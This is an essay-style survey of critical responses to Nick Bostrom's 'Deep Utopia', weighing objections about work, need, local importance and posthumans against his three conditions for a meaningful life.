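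James sees the attraction of letting our "evaluative pupils dilate", but objects that "wasted motion is still just wasted motion". He would like people to notice more of what they already find valuable without lowering their standards for what counts. The disagreement matters for the definition because Bostrom requires a strong reason without saying what it must be strong compared with. If a reason only has to outweigh the reasons for doing other things, the reciter's reason becomes strong once there is no famine she could be relieving instead. If it has to be strong in itself, the end of famine means she gives up less by reciting, but her reason is no stronger than before.

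The comparison with alternatives seems the better reading for a purpose that fills a life, since such a purpose is hard to justify partly because of everything it displaces. But a purpose must do more than beat the alternatives. In a world with nothing better to do, counting blades of grass might do that and still be pointless. The reciter has the advantage that people already value poems and ancestors for their own sake, and did so long before they had so much free time.

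Alexander also complains that Bostrom filled the book with fables but set none of them in utopia. He thinks a fair test of the vision is whether one could write a story about people there whose lives outsiders would recognise as happy and meaningful, and he isn't sure he could. According to Arena Magazine, Bostrom acknowledges that such a world is difficult to write about. His partial reply, which Jurvetson quotes, is that "interesting times" are often horrible for the people in them, while an uneventful future "can be a great place to inhabit".

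That is a good defence of quiet lives, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint. None of the three conditions requires a life to have a plot, so the complaint doesn't refute the definition. But the definition does require a purpose that fills a life, and nobody can judge whether a purpose does that without some picture of what the person does each day. Bostrom's examples seldom include that much detail. A story about the reciter might be easier to write than Alexander expects. She could lose her place on the seventh day in front of the whole village, or fall out with the only pupil who wanted to learn the poem.

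## Responses from reviewers and philosophers since 2024

Most reviewers of *Deep Utopia* wrote more about its imagined future and odd form than about Bostrom's three conditions, so some of their objections have little bearing on his definition. A reader can think the book far too long and still accept its account of meaning. But the account is wrong if a meaningful life has to be one that other people need.

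### Whether the world could ever be solved

Doubts about the solved world date from the first reviews in March 2024. Chace prefers what the writer Kevin Kelly calls a *protopia*, in which everything is very good and gets slightly better each day, so there is always another improvement to make. Discoveries might also be endless, because some processes, such as evolution, may be impossible to predict without running them.

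Bostrom's argument doesn't depend on problems running out. Even if new diseases kept appearing forever, a medical researcher would have little reason to spend forty years on one that a machine could cure in an afternoon.

This reply is a bit hasty because it assumes that there are enough machines. If problems are endless but computers are limited, some diseases will have to wait, and patients would rather have a slow human researcher than nobody. Bostrom told Clearer Thinking that AI would be cheaper as well as better, which would leave almost no demand for human labour. If machines cost very little to run, few diseases would have to wait. But he doesn't treat this as certain. Lucas Scripter (2026), in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, points out that Bostrom also considers how new desires, ambitious social projects and competition for status could keep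 people working indefinitely.

I think the order of events is a better reason for doubt than the supply of problems. Redesigning a brain looks harder than building a superintelligence, and it would take many decades to learn whether a treatment for ageing had side effects. People might therefore live for a long time with ordinary bodies and lifespans alongside machines that outdo them at everything. Bostrom agrees that study would keep its point longer than most activities, but the people who need a new purpose first will be those who have just lost their jobs.

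Scripter argues against the common reassurance that anyone who loses a job can find meaning in family, hobbies or civic life. Where a society treats a job as proof of respectability, a laid-off worker may have plenty of worthwhile things to do and still see himself as a freeloader. Scripter cites the economists Anne Case and Angus Deaton, who connect "deaths of despair" in the United States with the loss of working-class jobs and of the marriages and communities that went with them. He accepts that Bostrom may be right about a world where nobody has worked for a long time.

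Scripter's own view of meaning also challenges the definition. He favours "thick" theories, on which meaning comes from relations that a person builds up over her life. Bostrom's conditions don't mention a person's history, so if the researcher's laboratory closed and she immediately threw herself into an equally good cause, she might soon meet all three conditions again. A thick theory can explain why she would still have lost something that the new cause couldn't replace. Bostrom could reply that a cause takes years to absorb someone's energy and attention, so she wouldn't meet condition (i) straight away. But that wouldn't explain why her twenty years in the laboratory should still matter once she did meet it.

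### Whether a meaningful life has to be a needed one

Miloš Agatonović (2025) argues that Bostrom overlooks an intrinsic tie between work and meaning and values in human life. People have traditionally realised themselves through work, so a world without it might deprive them of more than Bostrom acknowledges. In a second 2025 paper, *Robot Autonomy and Post-Labor Utopia*, he adds that work is crucial to human self-determination and warns that people surrounded by autonomous machines could end up "enslaved by their own ideas".

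Karl Marx held a similar view as a young man. Harvey Lederman's 2025 essay *ChatGPT and the Meaning of Life* summarises the argument in Marx's 1844 notebooks that by producing what others need, people come to recognise those others in themselves and so fully realise their human nature. If Marx was right, no amount of golf or poetry could make up for the end of work that others need.

The economist Daniel Susskind, whose position Scripter discusses, thinks people find meaning in their jobs because that is where they spend most of their lives, and that they might find it elsewhere if they spent their days elsewhere. That is a reasonable answer if "work" means paid employment. If it means sustained effort, Bostrom can agree with Agatonović, since the woman who recites her people's epic works as hard as anyone. The objection is strongest if "work" means meeting other people's needs.

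Lederman, a philosopher at the University of Texas at Austin, calls work that meets others' significant needs "service" and thinks it is good in itself. He therefore thinks a solved world, which would no longer need such work, would lose something valuable. But he denies that this would make the world worse overall, because love, friendship and new works of art could more than compensate for the loss. He also sees a strange narcissism in regretting the end of disease because it deprives you of the chance to be a hero.

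That is a good answer to anyone who wants the diseases back, but it is less help to someone who is glad they are gone and still doesn't know what to do with her life. Lederman sympathizes with her. His wife's family comes from an Alpine valley in Italy where the village dialects have their own words for boiled, dried or seasoned chestnuts. The young people no longer speak the dialects, and some buy their chestnuts in a shop. Lederman thinks it is reasonable to grieve for the dialects, even though hardly anyone would go back to a time when meals were less certain.

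Some readers of the book distinguish between local and global importance. A person matters locally if she is important to the people and traditions around her, and globally if the world as a whole would be worse without her efforts, even allowing for what machines would have done instead. The reciter matters a great deal locally and perhaps not at all globally. A machine could not easily help her to matter globally by leaving her a problem to solve, because removing a danger that people asked an AI to leave in place is hardly benevolent, and finding a theorem that the AI deliberately withheld is hardly a pioneering discovery.

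Bostrom's definition doesn't require global importance, and he can cite religion in support, since believers have long found meaning in tasks that an all-powerful God could do better. The comparison is imperfect because believers think God left those tasks undone on purpose, and leaving work undone on purpose is what seemed to spoil the theorem example. A believer would probably reply that God had better reasons than keeping people occupied.

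Local importance may also survive more widely than Bostrom expects. Lederman isn't convinced that a loving mother would have to step aside for a robot that never loses its temper. Many of a child's needs are small, and the value of people meeting such needs for each other might outweigh the benefit of having a machine meet them better.

*All Play and No Work?* (2025), a paper in the Journal of Ethics, presents a bleaker argument about work that people value for its own sake, such as philosophy and art. If AI could do such work more efficiently, the mere existence of that AI would undermine the meaning of human efforts, even for people who carried on. People would also have less incentive to continue, so humanity might lose many of its skills. The paper rejects a retreat into games and concludes that there is some reason to slow AI down.

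Lederman tests a similar thought on Alexander Fleming, who discovered penicillin. If we learned that aliens had discovered it thousands of years earlier, nobody would think Fleming's life was any worse, because he relieved enormous human suffering and the aliens did not. The example shows that being first isn't what matters, but it doesn't fully answer the paper, because the aliens left Fleming's patients for him to save, which a superintelligence would not do.

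Games are a closer comparison. Lee Sedol, a champion at the board game Go, retired after losing to a Google program, saying that even as the top player he would face "an entity that cannot be defeated". But chess is more popular than ever, more than twenty years after a computer beat Garry Kasparov. Machines seem to take away the point of being the best but not the point of playing. Something similar may be true of research. A mathematician who wants to add to human knowledge would lose her reason to work, but one who wants to understand a proof would not, because her understanding is no worse if someone else understood it first.

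Lederman also thinks that no machine can take away the job of becoming oneself. He means the slow creation of a character, including a person's sense of humour and her particular kind of patience, which he regards as an artistic achievement. This project could certainly fill a life, but few projects are closer to someone's everyday existence, so on a plain reading it fails condition (iii). Anyone who shares Lederman's view has a reason to think that condition is too strict.

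### Hammerton's verdict on the theory

In a November 2024 review, Hammerton calls Bostrom's theory "not groundbreaking" but thinks it deserves a place among the contending theories. In his view, Bostrom shows that at least one plausible theory allows people in utopia to have highly meaningful lives, but doesn't systematically defend that theory against its rivals.

The omission matters because much of Bostrom's optimism about meaning depends on the choice of theory. For instance, Scripter quotes the second half of Susan Wolf's formula about attraction and attractiveness, which adds the condition "and one is able to do something about it or with it". The man who spends his life listening to string quartets is attracted to something attractive, but it is doubtful whether he can do anything about it that a machine couldn't do better. Bostrom would have to explain why a theory without Wolf's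 extra clause is preferable.

Bostrom might start with a bedridden woman who loves her grandchildren and can do almost nothing for them. Many people would say that her love gives her life meaning. Wolf could answer that listening to the children's stories is already doing something, but then the man with the quartets is doing something too. Hammerton finds this kind of argument missing from the book. He suspects Bostrom would say that he never meant to go deeply into the technicalities of value theory, which is fair, but it leaves the theory undefended.

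Metz would be an obvious person to defend a rival definition. He called the book "brilliant" and "insightful" in an endorsement on Bostrom's website, but that doesn't show whether he accepts Bostrom's definition.

Hammerton also objects that Bostrom gives no way to weigh a shortage of meaning against other goods. This doesn't matter in easy cases, since curing a fatal childhood disease is obviously better than preserving a researcher's sense of purpose. But whether a government should reserve one branch of medicine for human researchers, if doing so would slightly delay cures for a mild skin condition, depends on how those goods are weighed.

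One of the book's own thought experiments could give a rough measure of how much someone values purpose. Davis, who reviewed the book for Arena Magazine, mentions a gamble in which heads gives you a perfect life and tails kills you, and Bostrom asks what odds you would accept. Someone could answer once for a blissful life without a purpose and once for an equally blissful life with one. If she would risk a 10% chance of death for the first and 15% for the second, she would accept an extra 5 percentage points of risk to have a purpose. That would only measure what she wants, however, and on an objectivist view she could be wrong about what purpose is worth.

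### Humans in a posthuman world

Ginevra Davis objects that Bostrom has put the wrong inhabitants in his utopia. She argues that anyone who lived to see a plastic world could change themselves almost without limit, and would want to, so most of the population would be posthuman or would never have been biological. Davis says Bostrom doesn't explore how such beings would fare. She finds this odd in someone who co-founded a transhumanist organisation, and wonders what world he is really writing about.

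The utopia Bostrom describes may partly resemble our own world. Davis notes that nearly all of his readers already live in a kind of abundance. She describes writing her review in a sandwich shop where nobody looked rushed during the lunch "rush", and says she couldn't tell whether it was heaven or hell.

Bostrom expects people to change. He told Clearer Thinking that presumably nobody would insist on human beings "in exactly their current forms" repeating the same activities for millions of years. He also said that a very different future can feel like "somebody else's life", because people's goals depend so much on where they are now. That seems a good reason to begin with humans, since the people who may have to choose a future are human and need to know whether they would want to become something else.

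The definition applies to persons of any kind, but it has an odd consequence for very large minds. The more a mind cares about day to day, the less lies outside its mundane existence. If a posthuman routinely looked after a thousand planets, a famine on one of them would be as much a part of her everyday life as a mortgage is of ours, so her reason to end it might not satisfy condition (iii). Bostrom could avoid this by taking "mundane" to mean self-interested, but then a mother's devotion to her children would probably satisfy the condition too.

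People who chose to remain human would have the opposite problem. Like the computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter, Lederman fears that superintelligence will be as incomprehensible to us as we are to cockroaches. He now feels part of humanity's search for knowledge, although he works in what he calls a backwater and can't follow every advance. He doubts that he would understand the machines' projects well enough to feel part of them. If he is right, he couldn't make the greatest causes of the time his own. Religious believers serve a God whose plans they admit they can't understand, but they trust that the plans are good, and people would need similar grounds for trusting the machines.

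### The lecture that stops early

Reviewers' most common complaint has little to do with the definition. Bostrom's fictional counterpart gives his last lecture on a Saturday in the "FTX Theatre", a joke about the failed cryptocurrency exchange. The crowd has spilled out of the door by the time the dean steps in.

Chace called it a "huge swerve" that Bostrom never reveals the meaning of life, and reported that even the book's fictional students say the answer "got lost in the literary upholstery". Hammerton enjoyed the playfulness more often than not, but found the lack of a proper conclusion jarring and predicted that detractors would want a book a third as long. In *What will we do when all our jobs are done for us?* (2024), The Spectator's reviewer admired the separate parts but thought that Bostrom had jammed four or five books into one, and that "you don't go home with anything". The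 reviewer also quoted Bostrom describing his own views as "complicated and uncertain and pluralistic-leaning, and not yet properly developed".

Speaking to Clearer Thinking in August 2024, Bostrom defended his approach. He designed the book as an experience to help readers think for themselves. He worries that whoever has to choose humanity's future might otherwise fall back on a "cached thought" or project a passing mood onto the whole future. Since their answers may depend on the attitude they bring, he wants them to be generous, open-minded and a little playful. An authoritative answer in the last chapter would have made it harder for readers to think for themselves.

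The Spectator's complaint is also a little unfair, because the dean doesn't interrupt the definition and readers get all of it. But a judge explains the law to the jury, whereas Bostrom would leave his future decision-makers with three conditions for a meaningful life and very little argument for preferring them to Wolf's or Metz's.
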